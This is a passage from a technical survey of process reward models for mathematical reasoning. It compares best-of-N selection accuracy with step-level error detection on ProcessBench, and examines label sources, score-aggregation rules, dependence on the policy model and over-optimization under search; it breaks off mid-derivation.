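Other experiments show similar reversals. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, compared a PRM trained on human step labels with a model trained to predict the final outcome from every step. The outcome-trained model was better at choosing answers on MATH-500 (73.9% against 69.1%) but scored lower on ProcessBench (37.6 against 56.6). The MATH-500 accuracies are averages over six policy models and five values of N from 8 to 128.

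More than half of that 4.8-point lead comes from one policy model, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. On its solutions, the outcome-trained model reached 62.4%, while the PRM reached 46.0%, below the 51.6% expected from picking a solution at random. Without this policy model, the average lead is about 2.5 points.

Jia and colleagues trained models with five earlier methods on the same solutions. The two methods that scored lowest on ProcessBench (29.1 and 27.8) were the best at choosing answers (54.2% and 53.8%). The method that scored highest on ProcessBench (38.1) came third at choosing answers (52.0%).

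### How overlooking an error can help

Suppose a policy model writes two solutions to the reflection problem. One undoes only two of the six applications but gets the right starting point by luck. The other makes an arithmetic mistake and gets the wrong starting point. A strict verifier finds an error in both, which gives no basis for choosing between them, so it picks the right answer half the time. A verifier that misses the flawed reasoning but detects the wrong answer picks the right one every time, so it scores higher on the best-of-2 test even though the strict verifier made no mistake.

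If a third candidate is correct throughout, both verifiers can succeed. Strictness therefore costs accuracy only when none of the candidates is sound. Let s be the chance that an attempt is sound, and l the chance that it reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. With N independent attempts, a perfect strict verifier picks a right answer with probability

$$1-(1-s)^N + l\,(1-s)^{N-1}$$

while a perfect judge of answers does so with probability

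$$1-(1-s-l)^N.$$

When s = l = 0.1 and N = 8, the strict verifier succeeds on 62% of problems and the answer judge on 83%. When s = 0.8 and l = 0.05, both succeed almost always. Strictness therefore lowers the success rate most on problems near the limit of the policy model's ability.

Zhang and colleagues use this argument to explain their reversal. They also found that the PRMs ranked in the opposite order from best-of-8 on ProcessBench solutions that reach a right answer through a wrong step. But if the argument is right, Monte Carlo labels should help most on olympiad problems, and on OlympiadBench the PRM trained on human labels picked correct solutions slightly more often (44.0% to 43.6%).

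The most lenient PRM in the table, which was trained on the Math-Shepherd data, didn't benefit either. It accepts about 94% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions and locates only 7% of the errors, yet it has the lowest best-of-8 score. The PRM with the highest best-of-8 score rejects more than half of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. A PRM can score well despite such rejections because best-of-N depends only on how it ranks the candidates for each problem. Best-of-N can penalise good checking, but this probably explains only part of the measured difference.

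### When the last step decides

When step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product, the lowest score has the most influence on which solution is chosen. Zhang and colleagues found that this score falls on the final step in more than 40% of solutions for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and the two EurusPRMs. If it were equally likely to fall on any step, the figure would be 20% for five-step solutions and 11% for nine-step ones. The final step usually contains the answer, so selection with these PRMs seems to depend largely on how they score the answer. The lowest score falls on the final step much less often with the team's own PRMs.

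Zhang and colleagues blame the habit of optimising PRMs for best-of-N, which is plausible, but the training labels could produce the same pattern. The EurusPRMs learned from labels for whole solutions, and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B learned to predict whether a solution will reach the correct answer. Such a model should give its most confident score at the end, when the answer is already written. Even a PRM that judges whether each step is correct may give its lowest score there, because the usual convention counts every step after an error as wrong. The 40% figure is therefore a reason to suspect that PRMs are judging the final answer, but it does not prove that they are.

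### Matching the rule to the score

A value estimate already includes the risk in all remaining steps. Suppose a completer solves a problem half the time, and a solution begins with ten steps that neither help nor hurt. Each step has a value of 0.5, and so does the solution so far, but the product of the ten scores is about 0.001 because it counts the same risk ten times.

The minimum can also mislead when the scores are values. The invented scores below are for two solutions, one that starts unpromisingly but reaches the key idea and one that starts well but goes wrong.

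| Solution | Values after each step | Minimum | Product | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the key idea late | 0.30, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.04 | **0.95** |
| Goes wrong late | 0.80, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 | **0.40** | **0.11** | 0.40 |

Only ranking by the last step's score selects the better solution. If the scores instead measured whether each step was correct, the last score might not reflect an early error, and ranking by the minimum or product of the step scores would be safer.

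Experiments partly support this rule. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that the last score did poorly for PRMs trained on human labels and much better for models trained on Monte Carlo or outcome labels. Snell and colleagues' Monte Carlo PRM also did best with the last score. They point out that this amounts to using the PRM like an ORM, yet the PRM still beat their actual ORM. They suggest that training on every step helps the model learn useful internal representations, even if the intermediate scores are never used.

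Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last step's score for Monte Carlo PRMs and the minimum or product of the step scores for the others. Their detailed best-of-8 results are less clear-cut.

| PRM | Labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1% | 64.2% | **64.5%** |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9% | **64.2%** | 63.4% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1% | **64.9%** | 63.5% |
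| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd labels | Monte Carlo | **65.4%** | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Whole solutions | 58.9% | 62.0% | **63.0%** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7% | 64.9% | **65.6%** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Filtered | 66.1% | **67.6%** | 67.1% |

The last score is best for only one of the four Monte Carlo PRMs here, and for none of them when the 72B policy model writes the solutions. On the 72B model's solutions, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B scored 69.4% with the product and 66.6% with the last score. Most of the difference comes from the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, where it scored 83.4% with the product and 67.1% with the last score. The product may have advantages that offset the repeated counting. For example, Lightman and colleagues note that it slightly favours solutions with fewer steps, which helps if short solutions are more often right.

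The choice of rule can change the ranking of PRMs. The PRM800K model scores 64.9% with the product, which Zhang and colleagues used in the label comparison, and 65.6% with the minimum. The minimum brings it close to the Monte Carlo PRM's 65.9%, although a different rule might have helped that PRM too. Gan and colleagues scored every solution by its last step, which suits an outcome-trained model better than one trained on human step labels, so the rule may explain part of the 4.8-point difference they found.

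The best rule for combining step scores also depends on whether a wrong step can be repaired. In mathematics, *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean and minimum worked well and the maximum worked poorly, since one good step can't make up for an error elsewhere. *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for models that use software tools, found that the maximum worked best. Its analysis of individual runs showed that the minimum and mean heavily penalise wrong steps even when the model later recovers and gets the right answer.

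### Labels that improve both scores

Better labels can raise both scores, so the reversal doesn't reflect an unavoidable trade-off. Zhang and colleagues also trained a PRM on the roughly 40% of the 860,000 solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed about the error. This PRM did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. The best-of-8 results hardly differed among the three PRMs.

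For their released PRMs, the team applied the same filter to 3 million solutions and kept 1.5 million. The resulting 7B model scored 67.6% in best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, beating every PRM in the label comparison on both tests. Some of this improvement may come from the larger dataset. Hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels did much better on both tests after it.

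In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) improved Monte Carlo labels without a judge. They first compared such labels with the expert labels in ProcessBench and found two kinds of mistake. A weak completer often fails even from correct steps, so the label places the error too early. A strong completer can repair an error and still get the right answer, so the label places the error too late. Labels were more reliable on problems the completer usually solved.

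Ding and colleagues therefore annotated wrong solutions only for problems on which the completer did well. For the steps just before the apparent error, they also replaced the hard label with

$$\hat y_t = \min\!\left(\frac{c_t}{SC},\,1\right)$$

where c_t is the share of completions from step t that succeed and SC is the completer's success rate when it attempts the same problem from scratch.

If the completer solves the problem 60% of the time, a step gets the label 0.375/0.6 = 0.63 when three of eight completions from it succeed, and 1 when five succeed.

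With 197,000 solutions, the resulting PRM scored 70.1% in best-of-8 on four test sets and 59.1 on ProcessBench. The PRM800K model scored 69.3% and 56.5. The correction may not work as well on other data. When Jia and colleagues applied the method to the Math-Shepherd solutions, the PRM scored only 29.1 on ProcessBench.

Gan and colleagues combined human step labels with outcome labels. For each step, their model predicts the probability α_t that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability β_t that it repairs a faulty one. The probability that the solution is valid after step t is then

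$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

Suppose a faulty step lowers p from 1 to 0.1. If a later step retracts the error with β = 0.8 and α = 0, p rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Step labels train the intermediate values of p, while outcome labels directly train only the final value.

| Labels used to train the model | Best-of-N | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
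| Outcome labels only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Both | **74.4%** | **65.8** |

Using only outcome labels, this model scores 18.6 points higher on ProcessBench than the outcome-trained model in the team's first comparison. The earlier model learned to predict failure from every step of a wrong solution, including the correct steps before the error. Much of its weakness at finding errors therefore seems to come from how it used the outcome labels, not from the labels themselves.

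### When the two tests agree

Across the eleven PRMs for which Zhang and colleagues report both scores, the correlation between best-of-8 and ProcessBench is 0.84. It falls to 0.33 without the team's own two PRMs, which lead on both tests. Among the other nine, a PRM's rank on one test is therefore a weak predictor of its rank on the other.

One reason is that best-of-8 scores are close together. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, ten public PRMs and the team's own two scored between 68.3% and 70.1%, with majority voting at 68.7%. On ProcessBench, the eleven of these PRMs with reported scores range from 26.6 to 74.3. A half-point difference in best-of-8 can easily come from the sample of solutions or the aggregation rule, so it is weak evidence that one PRM is better than another.

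*AgentProcessBench* provides evidence from outside mathematics. Human annotators labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by agents that search the web, call software functions or talk to customers. A step gets +1 if it helps, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Steps that depend on a mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to an unrelated subtask. Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

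Across the 20 language models tested as judges, accuracy at judging steps and accuracy at judging whether the run succeeded had a correlation of 0.81. This is consistent with the reversal because the judges range from small open models to leading commercial ones, and a more capable model is likely to be better at both tasks. Zhang and colleagues removed most of that effect by keeping the base model fixed and changing its training labels. Even among the 20 judges, some Llama and Qwen models with similar accuracy on outcomes differ markedly on steps.

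The benchmark's researchers also had five models choose among eight runs per task on GAIA, a set of research questions. One method took the first run the model judged successful, and the other used the model's step labels to choose among all such runs.

| Judge | Outcome verdict only | Outcome verdict, then steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | **43.4%** |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9% | **50.9%** |
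| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | **49.1%** |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6% | **64.2%** |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6% | **58.5%** |

Majority voting scored 49.1%, and coverage was 77.4%. The step labels helped in every case, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 53 tasks, so the gains were one to eight tasks. A yes-or-no verdict also leaves many ties, and a graded outcome score might have broken them as well as the step labels did.

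### Correct steps or useful steps?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N alone is a misleading test of a PRM, because it can reward a model for accepting bad reasoning. They recommend reporting a step-level test alongside it. The opposite conclusion is that correctness is the wrong target for a tool meant to raise accuracy. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, argue for this view and propose to score the beginning of a solution by how much it helps. For a solver s, a problem x and a partial solution p, the gain is

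$$g_s(x,p) = q_s(x,p) - q_s(x,\varnothing)$$

where q_s(x, p) is the solver's chance of success when it continues from p and q_s(x, ∅) is its chance from scratch. It equals the sum of the progress that Setlur and colleagues would credit to each step so far, if the same solver does the measuring.

Suppose a solver gets the class-average problem right 94% of the time from scratch and 90% of the time after the faulty seventh step. The step's gain is −0.04, which is close to zero, even though the step is wrong and should get a clearly low correctness score.

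To train their model, Zhou and colleagues cut 20,000 solutions to MATH problems at several points and had six small language models continue each beginning eight times. They averaged the normalised gains and turned them into 280,000 comparisons between beginnings for the same problem. Their model was the best or nearly the best evaluator tested at choosing among up to 128 solutions, and it beat three other evaluators in all 16 beam-search comparisons.

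These results are good evidence for the model, but weaker evidence for gain as a new target. When two beginnings belong to the same problem, the chance of success from scratch cancels:

$$g_s(x,p_i)-g_s(x,p_j)=q_s(x,p_i)-q_s(x,p_j).$$

Since all the training comparisons are of this kind, the model in effect learns to rank partial solutions by their average value across several solvers. Averaging over solvers and training on comparisons may matter more than the subtraction. The "correctness" PRM in the experiments also learned from Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels, which measure whether a solver can still succeed, so the study doesn't compare usefulness with correctness as human annotators judge it.

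If the only aim is to get more right answers, best-of-N is the more direct test, provided it uses enough problems and includes majority voting as a baseline. For that aim, a PRM doesn't need to detect errors that leave the final answer correct. A step-level test is still necessary when the reasoning itself has to be sound, as in teaching or proofs.

Usefulness also depends on which model continues the solution. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of their model with more weight on the weakest solvers and another with more weight on the strongest. The first version worked better with solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the second with solutions from the stronger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

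## How much do the results depend on which model wrote the solutions?

The same verifier can improve accuracy much more for one policy model than for another. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to choose among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B by 25 points and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by only 5.5.

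The policy model matters for three reasons. It determines the mix of right and wrong solutions the verifier chooses from. It also determines the style and length of the steps, which may differ from those in the PRM's training data. Finally, Monte Carlo labels train a PRM to predict how often one particular model, the completer, succeeds from a given step, but the policy model in the test is often a different one.

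### The mix of right and wrong candidates

Best-of-2 is the simplest case. Let p be the policy model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and let a be the chance that the verifier picks the right solution when exactly one of the two is right. Best-of-2 succeeds with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)a, so the gain over a single attempt is

$$\text{gain} = (2a-1)\,p\,(1-p).$$

If a verifier chooses between two solutions to a problem, and picks the right one 80% of the time when exactly one is correct, it improves on random choice by 15 percentage points when 50% of the policy model's solutions are correct. The gain falls to about 3 points when 95% are correct and about 1 point when 2% are correct, because the two solutions are then usually both right or both wrong and the verifier's choice rarely matters.

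A larger N gives a weak policy model more chances to produce a right solution, but it also makes the verifier's task harder. At p = 0.02, at least one of 64 solutions is right 73% of the time. In those cases, the verifier usually has to rank one or two right solutions above more than 60 wrong ones.

The table gives Park and colleagues' results for six policy models. The last two imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The third column of figures is the gain on MATH-500 divided by the share of problems that a single attempt gets wrong.

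| Policy model | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, best-of-64 | Share of failures removed | AIME, one attempt | AIME, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 32% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 33% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 23% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 27% | 8.9% | 11.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 46% | 7.8% | 18.3% |
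| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 44% | 14.1% | 26.7% |

The raw gains for the first four models differ by a factor of almost five, but the PRM removed between a quarter and a third of each model's failures, so most of the difference in gain comes from how often the policy models fail. The PRM that gave Llama-3.2-1B its 25 points on MATH-500 picked no right answers on the 60 AIME problems.

A policy model's average accuracy is only a rough guide to how much a verifier can improve its results. A model that scores 50% might have an even chance on every problem, or it might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, in which case no verifier can help. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solves 76% of MATH-500 problems in more than four out of five attempts. Majority voting gets nearly all of those right, so testing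 a verifier with this model depends on the remaining quarter.

### Labels tied to the completer

A strong completer can reach the right answer even from a wrong step, and a weak one can fail to reach it from a correct step. In the cosine solution, step 1 is correct and step 2 states a false identity. Suppose a weak completer reaches the right answer from step 1 in 5% of its attempts, while a strong one corrects the false identity in step 2 and reaches the right answer in 30%. With eight completions per step, the weak model's hard label for step 1 would be "incorrect" 66% of the time, and the strong model's hard label for step 2 would be "correct" 94% of the time.

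Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven Qwen completers with human labels from the PRM800K test set. Depending on the completer, the two agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. A larger completer does not necessarily produce better labels, since a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model agreed with the human labels slightly more often (65.5%) than a 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model (63.1%).

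The team then had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read the successful completions. If a later step explicitly corrected the step being labelled, the completion counted as a failure. Agreement with the human labels rose, but only to between 66.7% and 69.3%. On ordinary F1, the gap between the best and worst completers shrank from 17.7 points to 5.1, so much of the dependence on the completer seems to come from self-correction.

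Both best-of-8 and ProcessBench scores fell as Zhang and colleagues raised the share of completions that must succeed for a step to count as correct, from one-eighth to seven-eighths. A higher cut-off can exclude rescued steps, but it also rejects correct steps on problems that the completer often fails to solve. In their data, these rejections probably did more damage than the rescued steps.

When the policy model in the test differs from the completer, the PRM's error as a forecast of success has two parts. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write it as

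$$r_t - q_t^{\text{test}} = \big(r_t - q_t^{\text{label}}\big) + \big(q_t^{\text{label}} - q_t^{\text{test}}\big)$$

where r_t is the PRM's score and the two q's are the chances that the completer and the test policy reach the right answer from step t. If a step has a score of 0.85, the completer succeeds 80% of the time and the test policy 30%, then 0.05 of the error comes from the PRM and 0.50 from the change of model. Better training can reduce only the 0.05.

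The test used mathematics problems with images. On new problems similar to the training data, the PRM's errors centred on zero when measured against the original labels. When a weak 2-billion-parameter model continued the solutions instead, the PRM overestimated that model's success, most of all on an unfamiliar problem set. The error on that set combines two sources, because both the problems and the policy model were unfamiliar.

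Qiao and colleagues correct for overestimation by running several PRMs and giving more weight to the lower scores. The size of the correction depends on the scores and a fixed setting, not on the policy model. It should therefore help when the test policy is weaker than the completer, but it would move scores in the wrong direction when the test policy is stronger.

### How far the scores misstate success rates

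Park and colleagues measured the overestimation for each of the six policy models. They cut solutions off after each step, had the same policy model continue them several times, and compared the share of continuations that succeeded with the PRM's score. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between mean score and actual success rate across groups of partial solutions with similar scores, with larger groups given more weight.

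| Policy model | Calibration error, MATH-500 | Calibration error, AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 points | 23.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 points | 28.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.5 points | 40.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 points | 35.5 points |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13.1 points | 47.6 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 points | 50.8 points |

On AIME, overestimates account for at least 96% of the squared error for every policy model. On MATH-500, underestimates account for almost 30% of the squared error for the two reasoning models, compared with 8% for Llama-3.2-1B. Underestimates are likely to be more common for models that repair their own mistakes, because a PRM may give a low score to a step that the model later corrects.

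These gaps aren't all faults in the PRM, because its makers intended its scores to measure correctness. If a 1B model opens an AIME solution with a true statement, a score near 1 is correct for that step, even though the model will almost certainly fail to solve the problem. The study shows that such a score is a poor predictor of success, but this matters only when someone uses the score to predict success and not just to rank solutions.

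Deciding how many solutions to sample does require a forecast. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching a 99% chance of at least one success takes about ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p) attempts, which is 7 for p = 0.5 and 90 for p = 0.05. Before the policy model has written anything, the PRM's only input is the problem, so its score can't differ between a weak and a strong policy model. Park and colleagues found that the original scores led to about one attempt per MATH-500 problem for all six policy models.

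They then retrained the PRM's output layer on measured success rates. When the new scores set the number of attempts, up to 64, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 41 attempts and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 15. Llama's accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 47.6% when it used all 64 attempts and 22.8% with the original scores.

### Moving a PRM to another policy model

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did slightly better on average than majority voting when a 7B policy model wrote the solutions, but not when a 72B model wrote them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a 7B PRM has difficulty supervising a 72B model.

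On the 72B model's solutions, the PRM still beat voting on five of the seven test sets, including OlympiadBench (51.4% to 50.1%) and the Chinese entrance questions (77.7% to 73.8%). It trailed voting by 1.1 points on Minerva Math and by 8.5 on the science and mathematics questions from MMLU. Without the MMLU questions, it would have led by one point on average. Its lower overall average may therefore be due to one kind of question rather than the size of the policy model.

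Liu and colleagues used PRMs to guide searches with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They conclude that PRMs generalise poorly across policy models, because the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs gave poor results, sometimes worse than majority voting. But these PRMs did poorly with both policy models, while the Qwen PRMs did well with both, even though they were trained only on solutions from Qwen models. Low PRM quality could therefore explain the failures just as well as a mismatch between the PRM and the policy model.

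Liu and colleagues give evidence that a PRM may prefer the step length of its training data. The two RLHFlow PRMs have the same base model, but one was trained on solutions by a Mistral model, with 47 tokens per step and 237 per solution, and the other on solutions by a DeepSeek model, with 58 and 333. In a search that the paper describes in detail, the Mistral-trained PRM gave high scores to short solutions and ended with a wrong answer, while the DeepSeek-trained PRM led to a longer solution and the right answer. A single search can't show how large this bias is, but it is a reason to check PRMs for it.

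Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, tested transfer from weaker to stronger models directly. Their labels lie between soft and hard ones. If a share q of the completions from a step succeeds, the label is

$$y = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\!\big(1-q+q\,e^{\eta}\big)$$

which approaches the soft label q when η is small and the hard label when η is large. With one success in 16 completions, the label is 0.17 for η = 2 and 0.72 for η = 10, compared with a soft label of 0.06.

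The PRM trained on labels from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct chose among solutions by a stronger model, OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which solves 66.2% of MATH-500 in one attempt. Accuracy rose to 69.1% with four solutions and 70.4% with eight, then stayed there up to 64. The gain was much larger for a smaller PRM that chose among solutions by Mistral-MetaMath-7B, the same model whose solutions it was trained on. Accuracy rose from 29.4% to 35.6% with four solutions and 41.9% with 64.

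The team attributes the smaller gain to the PRM having learned to give low scores to steps from which the weaker model usually fails, even if a stronger model could succeed from them. This is plausible, but it can't be the only reason. The Mistral model fails more than twice as often, which leaves more room for improvement. The gains on MATH-500 also tailed off when DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct itself wrote the solutions, with no change of model.

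### Reasoning models

The biggest difference in style is between ordinary worked solutions and the output of reasoning models, which check their work, change approach and write short paragraphs such as "Wait, is that correct?" *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on four standard math models and three reasoning models. At each step, the policy model wrote five continuations up to the next blank line, and the program kept the one with the highest PRM score. Each cell gives the accuracy of one unguided attempt, then the accuracy with PRM guidance.

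| Policy model | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30% → 36.4% | 66% → 68.8% | 24% → 25.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 17% → 24.6% | 40% → 54.6% | 11% → 16.2% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19% → 21.6% | 43% → 52.2% | 10% → 14.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11% → 18.8% | 36% → 48.0% | 11% → 19.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |
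| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |

Guidance helped the standard models in all 12 cases and hurt the reasoning models in eight of nine. The exception is R1-Distill-Llama-8B on OlympiadBench, which gained 17.5 points, the most in the table. This gain contradicts the paper's statement that guidance consistently fails to help reasoning models, and the paper doesn't explain it. The result may be a misprint, because it is the only guided result above the policy model's coverage with four attempts (32%).

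The eight losses are small, between 0.7 and 4.6 points, but their direction is hard to attribute to chance. In some cases, guidance failed to help because there was little room for improvement. Qwen3-8B's coverage on MATH-500 rises only from 74% to 75% with four attempts, so even a perfect choice among them would barely help. But gpt-oss-20B's coverage on OlympiadBench rises from 47% to 55%, and guidance still lowered its accuracy.

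The reasoning models also did worse than expected. In Liang and colleagues' tests, a smaller Qwen model with majority voting scored higher on the much harder AIME problems than Qwen3-8B did on MATH-500 in Dontsov's study. A length limit or a fault in answer checking may have lowered the scores in Dontsov's study, and either problem could change the effect of guidance in ways that we can't see from the accuracies.

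To find out why guidance failed, Dontsov and colleagues examined the PRM's internal activations, the numbers that each of its 28 layers passes to the next. Using 12,000 steps from each policy model, they trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the PRM's final score from a weighted sum of that layer's activations. On steps from standard models, probes on the early layers predicted almost nothing, and probes in the second half of the network worked best. On steps from reasoning models, probes from the second layer on explained more than 60% of the variation in scores. Early layers have done little processing, so the team concludes that the PRM scores reasoning models' steps by superficial features.

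They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. In layer 15, they looked for features that respond much more to text by reasoning models than to text by standard ones. They scored each feature by dividing its average activation on reasoning-model text by the sum of its averages on both kinds, so a score of 0.5 means it responds equally to both on average. They used 72 pairs of text samples for the search and another 36 pairs as a check.

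Of the 32,768 features, 50 passed with scores above 0.7. Ten respond to mathematical content, such as equations or words like "remainder" and "perimeter". The other 40, or 80%, respond to spacing, punctuation, special characters and similar formatting.

The 80% figure doesn't mean that formatting determines 80% of the PRM's score. The team selected these features because they distinguish the two kinds of text, and formatting is one of the most obvious differences. Selecting features this way would probably turn up many formatting features even in a PRM that scored steps entirely by content. The formatting group also includes features for Greek letters and mathematical symbols, which are arguably content.

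A direct test would be to switch off the features, or reformat the steps without changing the mathematics, and see whether the scores change. The study reports neither test. The probes show that simple information is enough to predict much of the score, but not that the PRM relies on it. The accuracy results are therefore better supported than the explanation for them, though they come from a single PRM.

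Park and colleagues' results suggest that how the PRM is used also matters. With the same PRM, best-of-64 raised the accuracy of both R1-distilled reasoning models on MATH-500 by more than ten points. Beam search with 64 candidates per step did better than best-of-64 for all four ordinary models but worse for both reasoning models, scoring 70.2% against 82.4% for the Llama version and 82.8% against 86.4% for the Qwen version. The PRM apparently ranked these models' finished solutions better than it chose their next steps. A step that questions earlier work may get a low score even when it would lead to a correction, and a search that drops such steps removes the behaviour that makes these models effective.

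The best-of-64 result is a fairly weak success, though, because it is compared with a single attempt, and Feng and colleagues found that reasoning models showed no gain over majority voting.

### PRMs that allow for self-correction

Xie and colleagues' PRM comes close to addressing the problem, because its labels distinguish correct steps from wrong steps that a later step repaired. Their 7B model scored 30.4 on ProcessBench when trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels and 44.3 when trained on the corrected labels. The team then repeatedly replaced labels that differed strongly from the PRM's own scores and retrained it, which raised the score to 57.4.

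When choosing among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the final version of the PRM reached 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%). Neither Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct nor the models that wrote the ProcessBench solutions are reasoning models. The results show that allowing for self-correction improves the labels, but they don't test whether the PRM can score solutions full of self-correction.

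Gan and colleagues' model goes further in principle, since its score can rise again when a step corrects an earlier error, but their best-of-N tests included only one reasoning model.

The tiny network by Liang and colleagues is still the most encouraging result for scoring steps written by reasoning models. But it learned only from final answers, so it doesn't show that a PRM can judge whether each step is correct.

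### What an evaluation should report

A best-of-N result is hard to interpret without the policy model's name, version and single-attempt accuracy, along with the majority-vote accuracy and coverage for the same N solutions. Papers should also report sampling settings and length limits, because these can change a reasoning model's accuracy more than a verifier does. For reasoning models, readers also need to know whether the PRM scored the full reasoning or only the final write-up.

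Papers should report results separately for each policy model, because a single model can dominate the average, as the reasoning model did in Gan and colleagues' first comparison. At least one policy model should come from outside the families that wrote the training solutions, and papers that use Monte Carlo labels should name the completer.

A further test could control for how often each policy model is right by giving the verifier four correct and four incorrect solutions per problem, all from the same model. Random selection would then score 50% for every policy model. If the test also used the same problems for every model, limited to those with enough correct and incorrect solutions from each, differences in the verifier's accuracy would reflect how well it judges each model's writing.

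## What happens when search pushes hard on the scores?

Generating more candidates and keeping those with the highest PRM scores usually improves accuracy at first and then stops helping. With a weak verifier, it can lower accuracy. A larger pool contains more wrong candidates that the PRM overrates, and choosing the highest score tends to select them.

### Why the winner tends to be overrated

Suppose a search must choose among one sound continuation and several faulty ones. The PRM gives the sound one 0.8 on average and each faulty one 0.6, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

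| Faulty continuations | Highest faulty score, on average | Chance the sound one wins | Chance with a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.68 | 82% | 25% |
| 15 | 0.77 | 59% | 6% |
| 63 | 0.83 | 38% | 2% |

The PRM is as likely to overrate a continuation as to underrate it, so no single score is biased. But the highest score among the 63 faulty continuations almost always belongs to one that the PRM overrated, and on average that score is higher than the sound continuation's 0.8. Even in the largest pool, picking by PRM score is still far better than picking at random.

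Best-of-N makes this choice once, among finished solutions, while a step-level search makes it at every step and has to keep at least one sound beginning each time. If each selection has a 5% chance of dropping all the sound beginnings, at least one survives ten selections 60% of the time and thirty selections 21% of the time.

Later selections may also be less reliable than early ones. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that a PRM's scores predicted eventual success less well as the reasoning got deeper. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) show theoretically that partial solutions that cannot succeed are more likely to get misleadingly high scores as depth increases.

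### A ceiling for best-of-N

The simplest case is a verifier that only accepts or rejects finished solutions. Let p be the share of the policy model's solutions to a problem that are right, and α the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Assume for now that it accepts every right solution. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, it accepts all 30 right solutions out of 100, along with 14 of the 70 wrong ones. Best-of-N returns one of the accepted solutions, which is right with probability 30/44, or 68%. More samples don't help, because they add right and wrong solutions to the accepted group in the same proportion. For large N, accuracy therefore approaches

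$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove this limit. They conclude that false positives cap accuracy, while false negatives only slow progress. However, they prove the claim about false negatives only for α = 0, when every accepted solution is right. If the verifier also rejects a share β of the right solutions, the limit becomes

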